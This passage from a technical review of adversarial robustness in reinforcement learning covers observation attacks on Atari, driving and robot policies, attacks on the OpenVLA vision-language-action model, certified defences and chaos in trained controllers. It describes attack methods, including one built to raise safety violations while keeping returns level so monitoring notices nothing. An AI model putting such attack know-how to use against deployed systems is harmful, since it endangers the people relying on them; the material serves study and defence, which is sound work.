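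A policy whose actions depended closely on the traffic would probably have responded to at least one of these distortions. PPO seems more likely to have learned to do nearly the same thing whatever it observed, such as holding its lane at a steady speed. A policy that always chooses the same action has an unlimited exact threshold, but that doesn't make it trustworthy with a poor sensor. The comparison with SAC is imperfect because SAC controls the car with continuous actions.

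Mohan and colleagues did not test which explanation is right. They could have given the policy a constant observation, or observations recorded in a different episode, and checked whether its return stayed the same. Counting how often the policy chose each action would also have helped.

SAC's result on Highway is better evidence of tolerance. Averaging the last three observations roughly halved the policy's score, so it clearly uses its input, yet the attacks left its return at the clean level. However, the attack budget was small. An l2 budget of 0.05 spread evenly over 25 readings can change each one by only 0.01.

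### Robots that act on camera images

Vision-language-action models are large networks that turn a camera image and a written instruction into robot movements. Many learn by imitating demonstrations rather than by maximizing rewards, so they are not strictly deep reinforcement learning policies. As in reinforcement learning, though, one bad movement changes what the robot sees and does next. Experimenters usually score them by the share of tasks they complete.

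In *ADVLA*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2025) attacked OpenVLA, a model with public weights, on simulated robot-arm tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. Their attack uses PGD to change the image features that the model passes to its language network. They ran 500 trials at each budget on each of four groups of tasks. The average failure rate was 23.5% without noise, and the attack raised it to 39% at 2/255, 91% at 4/255 and 100% at 8/255. With random noise, the failure rate was between 24% and 25% at every budget.

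The success rate therefore falls from the first budget tested, and most of the fall comes between 2/255 and 4/255. Part of that steepness comes from the experiment's design, because the attack took more steps at larger budgets (two at 2/255, four at 4/255 and eight at 8/255). At a fixed budget of 4/255, going from four steps to six increased the failure rate from 91% to 100%. Extra steps might also have raised the 39% failure rate at 2/255, which would make the start of the curve steeper.

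A test at a single large budget can miss all of this. *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (Tai, 2026) cites earlier work in which a PGD attack at 16/255 cut OpenVLA's success rate on LIBERO from 95% to under 5%. In *ADVLA*, failure was already complete at 8/255.

Some attacks have no pixel budget. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) used a single textured 3-centimetre sphere against two other vision-language-action models, RDT and Pi0, and reduced their average success by 31% to 40% across 13 tasks. That result is one point on a curve that might plot success against the size of the sphere.

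#### Agents with a world model

In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested four reinforcement learning agents that act on camera images. All four are versions of Dreamer, which learns a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will develop, and trains its policy on those predictions. When it acts, Dreamer keeps a running memory that it updates with every new image. The agents performed ten robot-arm tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark and ten tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, such as walking and balancing a pole. Each result is an average of 20 runs.

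The experimenters gave the attacker five alternative losses to raise:

- The policy's action probabilities move away from their clean values.
- The policy's actions become more random.
- The agent's estimate of its future reward falls.
- The memory drifts from its clean state.
- The memory's prediction conflicts with what the image shows.

They ran each attack with a single gradient step and with ten. Lowering the reward estimate did the most damage in 32 of the 80 agent-task pairs, and making the actions more random did the most in 28. An experimenter who used only one of the five attacks would have missed the most damaging one in at least 60% of the pairs.

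Random noise reduced performance, though far less than aimed noise did. On the Control Suite tasks, the basic Dreamer agent scored 943 out of 1,000 without noise and averaged 804 across the range of random-noise budgets. In the Atari and OpenVLA results, by contrast, random noise had no clear effect.

The appendix to *ARB4WM* gives separate curves for all 20 tasks. On some tasks, performance collapses abruptly once the perturbation passes a small threshold, but averaging over tasks hides this pattern. These agents had no robust training, so a fairly level start followed by a sudden drop can also occur in policies that weren't trained to resist noise. The threshold depends on the attack, because using a different loss can shift the drop to a different perturbation budget.

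An attacker can produce such losses without access to the victim's network. In a test on one reaching task, the experimenters computed perturbations on one agent and applied them to the others, at budgets from 0 to 0.16. Averaged over the budgets, perturbations from the most effective source agent lowered the other agents' scores by about 76% of the maximum, and those from the basic Dreamer agent lowered them by about 55%.

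### How many frames the adversary attacks, and when

The budget ε limits the change at each step but not the number of steps the adversary may attack, so two attacks with the same ε can differ greatly in total perturbation. *ARB4WM* compares several attack schedules on four Control Suite tasks, using budgets of 0, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12. The scores below are normalised areas, averaged here over the four agents, where 1 is the maximum possible performance. The aimed attack creates a conflict between the memory's prediction and the image.

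| Frames attacked | Aimed attack | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.553 | 0.890 |
| First half of the episode | 0.725 | 0.915 |
| Second half of the episode | 0.804 | 0.931 |
| Every second frame | 0.784 | 0.918 |
| Every fourth frame | 0.940 | 0.955 |
| Every sixth frame | 0.954 | 0.959 |

Adversarial noise on every fourth frame did less damage than random noise on every frame. The damage shrank faster than the number of attacked frames. Even if the clean score had been 1, the maximum, attacking every fourth frame would have lowered it by 0.060, and attacking every frame by 0.447. Attacking a quarter of the frames therefore caused at most about 13% of the loss from attacking all of them.

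The experimenters suggest that clean images arriving between attacks help the agent correct its memory, and they call the result a frequency threshold. The table is consistent with a threshold, but also with a steep, smooth decline, because it has no schedule between every second and every fourth frame. A better attack might also do more damage when applied to every fourth frame, since the aimed attack in the table was the most damaging of the five in only 4 of the 80 pairings.

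With the same number of attacked frames, attacking the first half of the episode did more damage than attacking the second half for all four agents. *ARB4WM* attributes this to errors that remain in the agent's memory after the attack stops. An early attack can also spoil the rest of the episode in ways that don't depend on memory, while a late attack leaves the reward already earned intact. For example, a walking robot that falls in the first half must get up again even if it has no memory. Restoring the memory to a clean state at the halfway point would show how much of the difference comes from memory.

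*Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (Wang and Liu, 2025) studies an adversary that acts only once, before the first of 800 steps. The task is Overcooked, a cooking game in which one policy controls two characters. The adversary may make up to three changes to the kitchen, such as leaving an onion on an empty counter. On a layout called Cross, the adversary's changes reduced the average score of one group of agents from 399.5 to 5.0, and randomly chosen changes reduced it to 36.1.

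The experiment shows that even a single intervention can have a large effect if it lasts. It does not quite show that a single moment of noise can ruin an episode, because the onion is really there and stays on the counter until someone moves it, so the policy keeps receiving an unfamiliar observation. In an observation attack, a false reading disappears as soon as the adversary stops.

When several policies work together, the effect of an attack depends on how many of them the adversary targets as well as on ε. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, derive an upper bound on the extra safety violations that an observation attack can cause. The bound grows in proportion to ε and to the square of the number of attacked policies. In tests on HalfCheetah, with several policies controlling the robot, the number of attacked policies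 also mattered more than ε.

### Level returns under attacks on safety

Zhu and colleagues found that the return on HalfCheetah stayed roughly level as the perturbation budget grew. This is weak evidence of tolerance, because their adversary is designed to increase safety violations while keeping the return close to its clean value, so that anyone monitoring the return notices nothing. An adversary designed to lower the return might have done so at the same budgets.

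Fan and colleagues also aimed their attack at safety. On a driving task in the simulator MetaDrive, the average return was 256.5 without an attack, and 254.7, 255.8 and 246.7 at budgets of 0.003, 0.005 and 0.007. Return fell by less than 4% even at the largest budget, so a test that allowed a 5% loss would classify all three budgets as harmless under this attack, although safety violations increased.

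On DroneRun, a simulated flying task, the return increased with the perturbation budget. A safe controller often gives up some reward to stay within its limits, so an attack that pushes it past those limits can increase both the reward and the violations. A tolerance threshold for such a task therefore needs a separate margin for safety cost.

### The shapes compared

All these return curves come from games or simulators, although Fan and colleagues also ran their attack on a physical mobile robot. Under aimed attacks, return stays level at small budgets and then falls for the robustly trained Atari policies and on some of the *ARB4WM* tasks. The Highway results are almost level up to the largest budget, so they don't show where a fall would begin. The budgets in the table use different norms and units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable between rows.

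| Source | Policy and task | Attack | Budgets | Shape of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | DQN, TRPO and A3C on four Atari games | FGSM | Several, including 0.001 | Immediate fall in many cases |
| Tekgul and colleagues | Ordinary DQN, PPO and A2C on three Atari games | FGSM and fixed perturbations | 0 to 0.01 | Early fall, almost always complete by 0.01 |
| Tekgul and colleagues | The same policies | Random noise | 0 to 0.01 | Flat throughout |
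| Tekgul and colleagues | Robust DQN on Pong | Five aimed attacks | 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 | Flat to 0.01, then collapse |
| Tekgul and colleagues | Robust DQN on Freeway | Five aimed attacks | 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 | Nearly flat to 0.02, then fall |
| Mohan and colleagues | DQN and SAC on LunarLander | FGSM, PGD, JSMA | 0 to 0.05 | Net loss, with no starting point given |
| Mohan and colleagues | PPO on LunarLander | FGSM, PGD, JSMA | 0 to 0.05 | Rise, then fall |
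| Mohan and colleagues | DQN, PPO and SAC on Highway | FGSM, PGD, JSMA | 0 to 0.05 | Flat or nearly flat throughout |
| *ARB4WM* | Four Dreamer agents on 20 tasks | Five aimed attacks | 0 to 0.12 in the timing test | Fall on average, sudden collapse on some tasks |
| *ADVLA* | OpenVLA on LIBERO | PGD on image features | 0, 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 | Immediate fall, complete at 8/255 |
| *ADVLA* | OpenVLA on LIBERO | Random noise | 0, 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 | Flat throughout |
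| Fan and colleagues | Safe driving controller in MetaDrive | Attack on safety | 0, 0.003, 0.005, 0.007 | Nearly flat, while violations rise |

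## When a perturbation is too small to change the chosen action

A flat return curve doesn't show whether the policy kept choosing the same actions, so one has to check individual decisions. When a policy chooses from a few actions, as a DQN playing Pong does, some noise is too small to change its choice. The choice changes only when the noise gives a different action the highest score, or Q-value.

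### The margin of a single decision

Write m(s) for the action margin of a state s, the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the move. Take a policy with two readings and two moves, and let "left" lead "right" by 0.07. The lead grows by 0.6 for each unit of the first reading and by 0.8 for each unit of the second. Lowering both readings by 0.05 reduces the lead by 0.05 × (0.6 + 0.8) = 0.07, which is all of it, so the l-infinity margin is 0.05. As long as the network behaves linearly,

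l-infinity margin = lead ÷ (sum of the absolute rates)

l2 margin = lead ÷ √(sum of the squared rates)

The l2 margin in the example is 0.07 ÷ 1 = 0.07.

The first formula helps explain why policies that act on images are so fragile. If each of the 28,224 inputs of an Atari policy changes the lead by only 0.001 per unit, the rates still add up to 28. A lead of 0.07 then disappears at a perturbation of 0.0025, which is less than one grey level.

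The gap between the Q-values of the chosen action and the next-best action doesn't measure robustness by itself. Multiplying every Q-value by ten makes the gap ten times as large, but it also makes the Q-values ten times as sensitive to changes in the observation, so the smallest perturbation that changes the action stays the same size.

### From one decision to a whole episode

If the policy and the game are both deterministic, and the budget is smaller than every margin along the clean trajectory, the attack never changes an action. An observation attack doesn't alter the game itself, so the episode starts in its usual state. The budget is too small to change the first action, so the game reaches its usual second state. The same reasoning applies there and at every later step. The game therefore stays on the clean trajectory, and margins in other states don't matter.

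If the budget is slightly larger than the smallest margin, the adversary can wait for that one state and change the move. So for a single episode

exact threshold = the smallest m(s) along the clean trajectory

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) make the first half of this argument in *CROP*, using proven lower bounds on the margins instead of their true values. If the perturbation budget is below the smallest bound on the trajectory, no action changes and the return is the same as without noise.

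When the game includes random events, the threshold applies only to one starting state and one set of random draws. A threshold that covered every episode would be the smallest margin in any state that a clean episode can reach, which is often much lower. The argument also requires the policy to respond only to its current observation. If an agent has a memory, as Dreamer does, noise could alter that memory without changing the action at that step, and the altered memory could change an action many steps later.

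### Longer episodes have smaller thresholds

The flip curve F(ε) is the share of states visited in clean episodes whose margin is at most ε. If 1 state in 1,000 has a margin of 0.002 or less, F(0.002) is 0.1%. That sounds safe, but the adversary needs only one such state in the episode. If the steps were independent, the chance of meeting at least one in H steps would be

1 − (1 − F(ε))^H

which is about 63% for F = 0.1% and 1,000 steps.

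| Share of states the adversary can flip | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |

The threshold shrinks as episodes get longer, at a rate that depends on the shape of the flip curve F near zero. If F grows in proportion to ε, an episode ten times as long has a typical threshold one tenth as large. If F grows with the square of ε, the threshold falls by a factor of only about three. It stops shrinking only if every state's margin is at least some fixed positive size.

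Steps in an episode aren't independent, because neighbouring states look alike. If vulnerable states come in runs of ten, then at F = 0.1% the chance of a flip in a 1,000-step episode is about 10%, instead of the 63% expected if steps were independent.

Wu and colleagues found such clustering in Pong, where their lower bounds on the margin rise and fall with each point played. The bound is low when the ball starts moving towards the opponent, rises as the ball comes back, and is highest as the ball nears the policy's paddle. It drops sharply when the opponent misses and the ball leaves the screen. The policy's actions are therefore easiest to change when its paddle has little to do. A decision that hardly affects the score may set an episode's exact threshold.

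### Proving that a move cannot change

A successful attack proves that the margin is small, but the margin may also be small when an attack fails. Showing that it is large requires a certificate, which is a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the chosen action.

Zhang and colleagues use convex relaxation to certify that no perturbation within a given budget can change the chosen action. They start with the range of inputs the budget allows and calculate, layer by layer, a range that must contain each unit's output. The action is certified if it still scores highest in the worst case. Because the ranges are wider than necessary, the method can fail to certify an action that no allowed perturbation would change.

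*Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) uses networks designed so that their outputs can't change faster than a fixed rate as the input changes. If no Q-value moves by more than L per unit of l-infinity noise, noise of size ε can't shrink the chosen action's lead over the next-best action by more than 2Lε. Noise smaller than the lead divided by 2L therefore can't change the action.

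The action certification rate is the share of actions in a clean run that are guaranteed not to change under any perturbation within a given budget. Subtracting it from 100% gives an upper limit on the share of actions that some perturbation within that budget could change. The share that an attack does change gives a lower limit.

The two limits can be far apart. Zhang and colleagues trained two robust Pong policies at a budget of 1/255, one against PGD attacks and the other using convex bounds. Both kept a perfect score of 21 under attack, but the certification rate was 0% for the first and 100% for the second. A rate of 0% may therefore reflect the method of proof more than the policy.

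Training a policy with bounds doesn't guarantee that the bounds hold in every state. Korkmaz (2021), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, tested policies from the same family with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the policy's action. It found such perturbations smaller than 1/255 on RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway. Korkmaz concludes that the attack overcomes the certified defence. But a sound certificate for a state rules out any successful attack there within the certified perturbation size, so these states probably had no certificate.

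### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee without analysing the network's layers, but it replaces the original policy with a new one. The smoothed policy makes many copies of each observation and adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every input of every copy. It runs the original network on each copy, counts how often the network chooses each action, and takes the most frequent one.

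Let q1 be the share of copies that give the winning move and q2 the share that give the runner-up. The certified radius is

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(q1) − Φ⁻¹(q2))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. A share of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. No perturbation with an l2 length below R can change the smoothed policy's move.

A perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so each move's share can't change much. Φ⁻¹ of any move's share changes by at most ‖δ‖/σ. Since the winner's value can fall and the runner-up's can rise by at most this amount, the two can't meet until 2‖δ‖/σ equals the original gap between them. Solving for ‖δ‖ gives R.

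With σ = 0.05, q1 = 0.6 and q2 = 0.4, the standard normal quantiles of q1 and q2 are 0.253 and −0.253, so R = 0.025 × 0.507 = 0.0127. R is an l2 length, and changing all 28,224 values of an Atari input by e produces a length of 168e. The certificate therefore covers a change to every value only up to 0.0127 ÷ 168 = 0.000075, about a fiftieth of a grey level. It covers a change to a single value up to three grey levels.

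The smoothing noise is far larger than the perturbations it protects against. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.05 on 28,224 inputs has a typical length of 8.4, more than 600 times the radius in the example. A network trained without such noise may play badly when it is added to the inputs.

#### The cost of counting votes

The policy can test only a limited number of copies, so the true shares are unknown. The usual correction lowers q1 and raises q2 by a margin of error. For 95% confidence and m copies, this margin is √(ln 20 / 2m), which is 0.122 for 100 copies and 0.012 for 10,000. Even if all 100 copies agree, the correction lowers q1 from 1 to 0.878 and raises q2 from 0 to 0.122, so the radius can't exceed about 1.16σ. With 10,000 copies, the limit is about 2.25σ.

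Wu and colleagues used 10,000 copies, and each decision took between two and nine seconds. That is too slow for the Walker2D robot, which has to make 125 decisions a second.

The 95% confidence applies to each state separately, but an exact threshold requires every certificate in the episode to be correct. Wu and colleagues give the combined confidence as (1 − α)^N, where α is the error rate for one state and N is the number of states the adversary may attack. With α = 5% and 500 states, that is practically zero. This formula is conservative, so the actual risk of a wrong certificate is much lower than it implies. Setting α to 0.01% per state guarantees 95% confidence for the whole episode, and with 10,000 copies it raises the margin of error only from 0.012 to 0.021.

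### Certified radii and clean scores

*CROP* averages each move's Q-value over the noisy copies instead of counting votes. It rescales the averages to between 0 and 1, which requires an estimate of the lowest and highest values the network can produce. Wu and colleagues tested policies on 500-step stretches of Atari games. On Freeway, a policy trained with RADIAL, a method that minimises the worst-case loss under attack, reached its largest certified radius of 1.6 at σ = 1. The certified radius for the policies of Zhang and colleagues exceeded 2.0 at σ = 4. Wu and colleagues describe the input as a colour image of 210 × 160 × 3 values, so a radius of 1.6 would cover a change of about 0.005 to every value, or 1.3 grey levels.

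These policies kept their clean score even at σ = 4, where the noise was four times the full range from black to white. Averaging over 10,000 copies may preserve enough of the picture to guide their actions. Or the policies may have stopped relying on the picture and simply kept moving forward, which earns points in Freeway anyway. In Pong, where the paddle has to follow the ball, only a σ of about 0.01 to 0.03 suited most policies.

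Sun, Gao and Weng (2024) argue in *Breaking the Barrier* that a range of Q-values estimated from a few episodes will often be too narrow, which would make the radius too large. In their example, two moves have average values of 3 and −3, with σ = 0.1 and 100 copies. The radius is 0.007 if the network's range is −10 to 10 and 0.086 if it is −3.5 to 3.5. Wu and colleagues maintain that any choice of range gives a sound certificate. They cut off Q-values outside the range before averaging, so the certificate should hold for a policy that does the same, but not necessarily for one that doesn't.

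Sun and colleagues avoid the problem by counting votes. They also train a denoiser, a network placed in front of the policy to remove the smoothing noise. The table compares their smoothed DQN with policies that were smoothed only after training. The radii are l2 norms, and the scores are averages without an attack.

| Policy | Pong radius | Pong score | Freeway radius | Freeway score | RoadRunner radius | RoadRunner score |
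|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN with denoiser | 0.0619 | 20.4 | 0.0774 | 34.0 | 0.0502 | 47,480 |
| RADIAL with denoiser | 0.1044 | 21.0 | 0.1134 | 33.0 | 0.0576 | 39,380 |
| Ordinary DQN, smoothed afterwards | 0 | −20.8 | 0 | 22.2 | 0 | 29,640 |
| RADIAL, smoothed afterwards | 0 | −21.0 | 0 | 22.2 | 0 | 13,420 |
| Zhang and colleagues' DQN, smoothed afterwards | 0.0615 | −21.0 | 0.0665 | 22.2 | 0 | 18,520 |

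A policy's radius does not by itself show how well the policy plays. The policy in the last row has almost the same radius on Pong as the ordinary DQN with a denoiser, so its actions are about as stable, yet it loses every point.

A policy with a certified radius of zero can still keep its score under attack. On Freeway, the RADIAL policy smoothed after training had a certified radius of zero, but its score stayed at about 22 at every attack budget up to 0.05. All the policies smoothed after training had the same clean score of 22.2, so the smoothing noise probably made them behave much the same, however they were trained.

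The best radii in the table are also close to the largest that 100 copies allow. Sun and colleagues used σ = 0.1 for Pong and Freeway and σ = 0.05 for RoadRunner in their tests of return. If they used the same values and 95% confidence here, the largest possible radii were 0.116 and 0.058. The RADIAL policy with a denoiser reached 90% of the maximum on Pong, 98% on Freeway and 99% on RoadRunner. More copies would probably have given larger radii for the same policy, and its smaller radius on RoadRunner is mostly due to the smaller σ.

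The figures are probably averages over states. If so, they don't give an exact threshold either, because the threshold depends on the smallest radius in the episode.

#### The smallest lead in 10,000 games

Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, measured something closer to that minimum. Most of their certificates concern the total return, but they also recorded the smallest lead that each policy's best move had over the runner-up in 10,000 games of CartPole, a task about balancing a pole on a cart. Their training method, CAMP, adds a penalty whenever the best move's lead is too small. The penalty on its own made training unstable, so the network imitates a second one that is trained in the usual way.

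For policies trained with two standard methods, the smallest lead was 0 at every noise level. A lead of 0 is a tie, which almost any perturbation can break, so the exact threshold for these policies was essentially zero across all those games. Under CAMP, the smallest lead was above 0 in 45 of 48 settings, but never more than about 0.0002.

Requiring one threshold to hold across 10,000 CartPole games is a harsh test, since each game lasts up to 200 steps and the full set can contain two million states. If the chosen action's small leads over the other action are spread evenly near zero, the smallest lead in a single game is typically 10,000 times as large as the smallest across all 10,000 games. A policy can therefore have a usable exact threshold in most individual games but no usable threshold that covers every game it plays.

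CAMP's clean performance was close to that of the standard method. When trained without noise, CAMP had an average return on CartPole of 200.0 out of 200, compared with 199.9 for the standard method. In a version of the task where the policy sees the last five frames, CAMP averaged 195.8 and the standard method 199.5.

#### Whose certificate is it?

A certificate from smoothing applies only to the smoothed policy, not to the network inside it. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), which trains policies to guide several agents to their goals, reports an average certified radius of 0.207 for its most stable policies. But smoothing with σ = 0.1 cut the success rate without an attack to about 65% for every policy tested. The study therefore deploys the unsmoothed policies, which have no guarantee, and uses the certificate only to check how smoothly they respond.

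### Continuous actions have almost no exact threshold

Each of the walking robot's torques responds gradually to the readings. For a small perturbation δ,

change in the torques ≈ J δ

where J, the Jacobian, is a table of rates with one row per torque and one column per reading. Suppose a knee torque rises by 3 per unit of one reading and falls by 2 per unit of another. A budget of 0.001 lets the adversary change the torque by 0.005, and a budget of 0.000001 by 0.000005. The change shrinks with the budget but never reaches zero, so there is no lead to overcome and no exact threshold.

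There are a few exceptions:

- **Clipping.** If the network outputs 1.4 and the limit is 1, the robot receives 1. When the absolute rates for that torque add up to 4, the adversary needs a budget of 0.1 before anything changes.
- **Saturation.** Many networks squeeze their output with the tanh function, which flattens out near −1 and 1. An input of 5 gives 0.9999, and the slope there is only 0.0002, so noise has very little effect. The effect isn't exactly zero, though.
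- **Flat regions.** Networks often use units that output zero for any negative input. If every path from the readings to a torque runs through such inactive units, small noise does nothing to that torque.

A whole episode has a positive exact threshold only if one of these exceptions protects all six torques at every step. A robot that always applies full torque in either direction might meet this condition except when it switches direction.

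An action attack adds noise directly to the torques, so without clipping the threshold is zero. Clipping can cancel the effect of small noise only if it is applied after the noise and the original torque was beyond the limit.

#### Bounding the change instead

Sun and colleagues make the same point about continuous actions and offer a different guarantee. Their smoothed PPO policy runs the network on many noisy copies of the observation and uses the median output for each torque. A perturbation of length ε can't push that median below the percentile Φ(−ε/σ) of the original outputs or above the percentile Φ(ε/σ). If ε is half of σ, each torque stays between the 31st and 69th percentiles.

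Action divergence is the width of this band divided by 2ε. It stayed nearly constant at budgets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so the band narrowed roughly in proportion to the budget. On Walker2D, the divergence was 5.03 for an ordinary PPO policy smoothed after training and 1.13 for the most stable policy tested. At ε = 0.1, the corresponding bands are 1.01 and 0.23 wide, in l2 distance across the six torques. Training can make the torques respond less to noise, but the guarantee still allows some change at any positive budget.

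### Policies that draw their actions at random

A stochastic policy is unchanged only if its action probabilities stay the same. If noise shifts the probabilities of three moves from 70%, 20% and 10% to 69%, 21% and 10%, the total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.01. Any change in the probabilities makes this distance positive, so a stochastic policy usually has no threshold below which noise leaves it exactly unchanged, even with discrete moves.

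Fixing the random draws restores a threshold below which a perturbation doesn't change the move. A program can pick a move by drawing a number between 0 and 1 and checking which move's share of that interval it falls in. If the clean and attacked runs use the same number, the move changes only when that number lies in the 1% of the interval that the attack reassigned to a different move. Each decision then has a margin, as in a DQN, though the margin also depends on the draw. Experimenters can avoid random draws by always playing the most probable move in tests, but they are then testing a slightly different policy.

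If torques are drawn from normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, shifting the mean by a small distance d gives a total variation distance of about 0.4 × d/σ. (Zhang and colleagues give a factor of 0.8, which fits a common convention where the distance runs from 0 to 2.) If σ is 0.2 and the mean shifts by 0.01, the distance is 0.02. The clean and attacked policies could then draw the same torque 98% of the time, but they would still draw different torques on about 20 of every 1,000 steps.

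The distance is hard to compute for most distributions, so Zhang and colleagues train PPO with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which limits it from above:

total variation distance ≤ √(KL divergence / 2)

In the example the KL divergence is ½ × (0.01/0.2)² = 0.00125, and the limit is 0.025.

Total variation doesn't work for a policy that outputs exact torques, such as DDPG, because the distance is 0 if two torques are identical and 1 if they differ at all, even in the tenth decimal place. Zhang and colleagues add hypothetical Gaussian noise to both torques before comparing them. The distance then grows gradually as the torques move apart, but its value depends on how much noise they add.

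### Thresholds made by rounding

Rounding can create an exact threshold that doesn't depend on the policy. If a program rounds an Atari image to 8-bit values after the attack, any change smaller than half a grey level, or 0.00196 on a 0-to-1 scale, disappears. This would remove the 0.001 perturbations that Huang and colleagues used to halve many scores.

Rounding to whole grey levels removes a change smaller than half a level only if the adversary makes the change before the rounding. This is the case when the adversary alters the stored image or the signal on its way to the screen, but not when they alter the numbers inside the program after their conversion to decimals. Zhang and colleagues add their noise to pixels already scaled to between 0 and 1. Their budget of 1/255 is one full grey level, so even rounding afterwards would not remove a full-strength change.

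Rounding can also make noise larger. A change of 0.002 is just over half a step, so it rounds up to a full step of 0.0039. The return curve becomes a staircase that is flat up to 0.00196, jumps, and is flat again up to 0.00588. An experimenter who tested budgets of 0.001 and 0.002 would find a sharp threshold between them caused by the image format.

This works only because a video game's pixels are digital from the start. A camera measures brightness on a continuous scale and rounds it, so a clean value can lie anywhere between two levels. Noise of 0.001 that brightens the scene evenly pushes about a quarter of the pixels over a boundary. Each of those pixels changes by a full level, so rounding doesn't remove the noise, and the average change in the image is still 0.001.

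The same applies to a robot's sensors. Suppose a program rounds each of Walker2D's 17 readings to one of 16 values. Small enough noise then changes nothing, so even a policy with continuous torques has a positive exact threshold. That threshold is too small to be of practical value, because an episode of 1,000 steps contains 17,000 readings, and one of them will lie very close to a rounding boundary. Half the gap between adjacent values is one thirtieth of the range, so if the readings are spread evenly, the closest is typically about two millionths of the range from a boundary.

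### The limits of computer arithmetic

Every program also rounds its numbers. In the common 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.00000006 apart, and adding less than half of that to such a number leaves it unchanged. No single threshold applies to all inputs, because the spacing gets finer towards zero. Amounts far smaller than any adversary would need can change a completely black pixel, which is stored as 0.

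Shorter number formats have larger gaps between the values they can represent. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in hardware for neural networks, the numbers between 0.5 and 1 are 0.0039 apart, about the same as the grey levels of an 8-bit image scaled to the range 0 to 1. Rounding to bfloat16 can therefore remove noise of 0.001 from a bright pixel but not from a dark one, where the spacing is several times finer.

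Rounding can also change a move without an adversary. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit of the result, so two computers may compute slightly different Q-values for the same observation. Some of the smallest leads that Wang and colleagues recorded are about this size. One is 1.49 × 10⁻⁸, or 2⁻²⁶, which is the spacing of 32-bit floating-point numbers between 0.125 and 0.25. A policy with such a lead could choose differently on another machine. Anyone counting changed moves under very small noise should therefore first compare two runs without noise, since some moves may differ even then.

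## How one small change spreads through an episode

When noise slightly changes one of a robot's torques, the robot ends up in a slightly different state. This changes the next observation, which in turn changes the next torque. This feedback continues after the noise has stopped, and it can shrink or magnify the difference.

A toy robot whose only reading is its lean can show both outcomes. Gravity makes the lean grow by 5% at each step, and a torque counteracts it:

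next lean = 1.05 × lean + 0.1 × torque

If the policy sets the torque to −k times the lean, each step multiplies the lean by (1.05 − 0.1k). The gap between two copies of the robot that start at slightly different angles changes by the same factor.

- With k = 1, the factor is 0.95 and the gap halves about every 14 steps.
- With k = 0.3, the policy corrects too weakly. The factor is 1.02 and the gap doubles about every 35 steps.
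- With k = 25, the policy overcorrects. The factor is −1.45, so the gap changes sign at every step and grows by 45%.

The physics is the same each time, and only the policy differs. For a robot with many readings, the factor becomes a table of rates. Ramesh and Ravindran (2022), in *Physics-Informed Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

∂f/∂s + (∂f/∂a)(da/ds)

where f describes the physics, s is the state and a is the action. The first term is the effect of the physics alone (1.05 in the toy robot), and the second is the effect of the policy's response (−0.1k).

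### The Lyapunov exponent

The largest Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the average exponential rate at which two almost identical trajectories separate. If d₀ is their distance at the start and d_t their distance after t steps,

λ = lim (t → ∞) lim (d₀ → 0) (1/t) ln(d_t / d₀)

The rate depends on the direction of the initial difference, and λ is the rate for the fastest-growing direction. For the toy robot's three policies, λ is about −0.05, 0.02 and 0.37.

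If λ is negative, nearby trajectories converge and a small disturbance dies out. If λ is positive, they separate exponentially until the gap is about as large as the robot's whole range of motion. A system is chaotic if nearby trajectories separate in this way but stay within a limited region.

While the gap is small, d_t ≈ d₀ × e^(λt). With λ = 0.1 per step, a gap of 0.0001 grows to about 1 in ln(10,000) / 0.1 = 92 steps. A gap 1,000 times smaller takes 161 steps, only 69 more. Even a gap the size of 64-bit rounding error, about 10⁻¹⁶, reaches about 1 in 368 steps.

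In such a system, shrinking the noise delays the divergence but gives no useful threshold for the trajectory. To keep the gap below 0.01 for 1,000 steps, the initial difference would have to be below 0.01 × e^(−100), or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁶. With λ = 0.005, the same calculation gives 0.00007, which is small but plausible. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses 1/λ, the Lyapunov time, as a rough limit on how far ahead anyone can predict the state.

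### Chaos in trained policies

Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured λ for policies trained with SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3 on seven tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite: moving a point mass to a target, balancing a pole on a cart, swinging the pole up, making a two-legged walker stand, walk and run, and making a two-legged cheetah run. They trained each policy with three random seeds and measured λ from 20 initial states per seed.

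From each initial state, they followed a set of perturbed copies for 1,000 steps, each starting 0.0001 away from the original in a different direction. Every ten steps they recorded how far the copies had moved apart, then shrank the gaps again so that the growth would not level off. These measurements give an exponent for each direction, and the largest is λ.

SAC and TD3 had negative exponents on the point-mass and pole tasks, so small disturbances died out. Dreamer V3 was mildly chaotic on those tasks, with exponents between 0.015 and 0.033. All three algorithms were chaotic on the walker and cheetah tasks. Dreamer V3's exponent was between 0.13 and 0.17 on the walker tasks but only 0.034 on the cheetah task, hardly more than on the point-mass task.

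Young and Pugeault also tested a controller that takes no action, and its exponent was 0 on every task. They conclude that the trained policies directly influence stability. But the comparison doesn't show that walking is naturally stable, because a walker that takes no action presumably falls and stays on the floor.

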